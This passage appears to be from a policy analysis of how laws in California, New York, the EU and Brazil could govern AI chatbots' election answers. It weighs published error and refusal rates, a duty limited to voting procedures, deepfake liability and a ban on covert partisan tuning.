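The American laws create enforceable duties for a few dangers. The convention covers nearly everything that worries campaigners, but it places no direct duties on companies. Brazil's senators tried to create an enforceable duty covering a broad harm, but failed because of the free-expression objection. A similar proposal in the EU would probably face the same objection, so a narrower duty would be a better choice.

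### Measuring and publishing without suppressing

A law could require providers to measure how their models treat political information and to publish the results, without requiring them to remove anything. California's law offers a template, although it covers different risks. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework. With each new advanced model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and say how far outsiders were involved. They may redact trade secrets but must explain what kind of material they redacted and why. They may not make materially false statements about the risks.

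For elections, the duty might cover the error rate on voting questions in each language, and the principles and standing instructions that govern political answers. Newspapers could compare providers before an election. Officials would see the same figures as everyone else and have no power to order a different answer, which removes most of the free-expression objection.

The rule would need to cover refusals too. Suppose two chatbots each receive 1,000 questions about voting. The first seriously misleads 60 people and refuses to answer 20 questions, while the second seriously misleads 10 people and refuses 600 questions. If the law required providers to report only the error rate, the second would look six times as good, and every provider would have a reason to refuse more questions.

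Publishing scores does not correct the problems they reveal, and a dominant company may be able to ignore a bad one. Providers would also be grading themselves unless the law required independent checks. Neither California nor New York requires outside audits in its final law, though MultiState expects campaigners to keep asking for them. In the EU, a duty only to publish would have to stand outside Article 55, which requires providers to mitigate systemic risks as well as assess them. Signatories of the Code could agree to publish such figures voluntarily in a common format, but a company with bad results would have little reason to join in.

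### Protection for election procedures only

A narrower rule would cover statements about when, where and how to vote, who may vote and which documents they need. Official sources settle these facts, so neither the provider nor a regulator has to judge political opinions. The provider would have to test its model's answers and correct errors quickly. The rule would not cover claims that an election was unfair or that a voting law discriminates.

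This design meets the objections about vagueness and free speech better than any other, but it depends on trust in the electoral authority. Where the government controls that authority, chatbots would have to repeat the government's version of election procedures. The law could reduce this problem by allowing answers to include the fact that a rule is being challenged in court or that other sources disagree.

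Article 55 covers only the most advanced models, so it would be an awkward place for such a rule. A separate rule could apply to any chatbot with, say, a million users in one member state, whatever model it runs on. Legislators would then not have to decide whether a wrong deadline is "specific" to high-impact capabilities.

Brazil's government has proposed another narrow target. João Brant, the digital policy secretary in the president's communications office, gave a presentation to the Chamber in September 2025, *PL 2338/2023 Desafios para a integridade da informação*, which advised against dealing with disinformation in the bill at all. He wanted the bill to address deepfakes that amount to fraud, mislead users and harm somebody else. Synthetic content would carry information about whether the person shown had consented, satire and parody would be protected, and developers could be liable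 for criminal deepfakes of public figures. This would cover a forged recording of a candidate more directly than a systemic-risk assessment would, and the candidate could complain as an identifiable victim. It would not cover false deadlines, political lean or persuasion with true facts.

### Limits on covert political tuning

The partisan model needs a different rule because the provider itself does the harm. A law could forbid providers to secretly tune a model in favour of a party, a candidate or one side of a referendum. The ban would cover instructions, training objectives and data selected for that purpose. A company could still offer a conservative or socialist chatbot if it told users about the political leaning, just as a newspaper can openly endorse a candidate.

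This rule is attractive because nobody has to define political neutrality. An investigator would examine what the company did and what it told the public, not whether each answer was balanced. The rule should be narrow, since almost any instruction about climate science or vaccines will strike someone as political. It should also cover tuning that a government has requested. Requiring providers to publish such requests would give some protection against the abuse that free-expression groups fear most.

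Violations of a ban on covert tuning would be hard to prove. A company could bias a model politically by choosing like-minded people to rate its answers, without writing anything down. Investigators would then depend on employees to come forward, and the ban would be hard to enforce without whistleblower protection, which New York's legislators removed from the RAISE Act before passing it. The ban would also miss accidental bias, such as the Dutch chatbots' tendency to recommend the same two parties. Published measurements would be more useful for detecting that kind of bias.

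Disclosing a model's political lean would let users choose another product and let rival parties point out the lean, though it would not by itself make people immune to persuasion.

None of these rules would do much for news sites that lose their readers. Brazil's bill would help more directly by making AI developers pay for the protected work they use. Zanatta and Rielli explain that rights holders could negotiate collectively, and that the amount would depend partly on the AI company's size. A newspaper would not have to prove that one model had caused its losses, which a systemic-risk assessment would probably fail to establish. But the bill as Zanatta and Rielli describe it ties payment to the use of articles in developing AI, so it would not compensate a site for readers lost to AI answers that draw on other publishers' articles.
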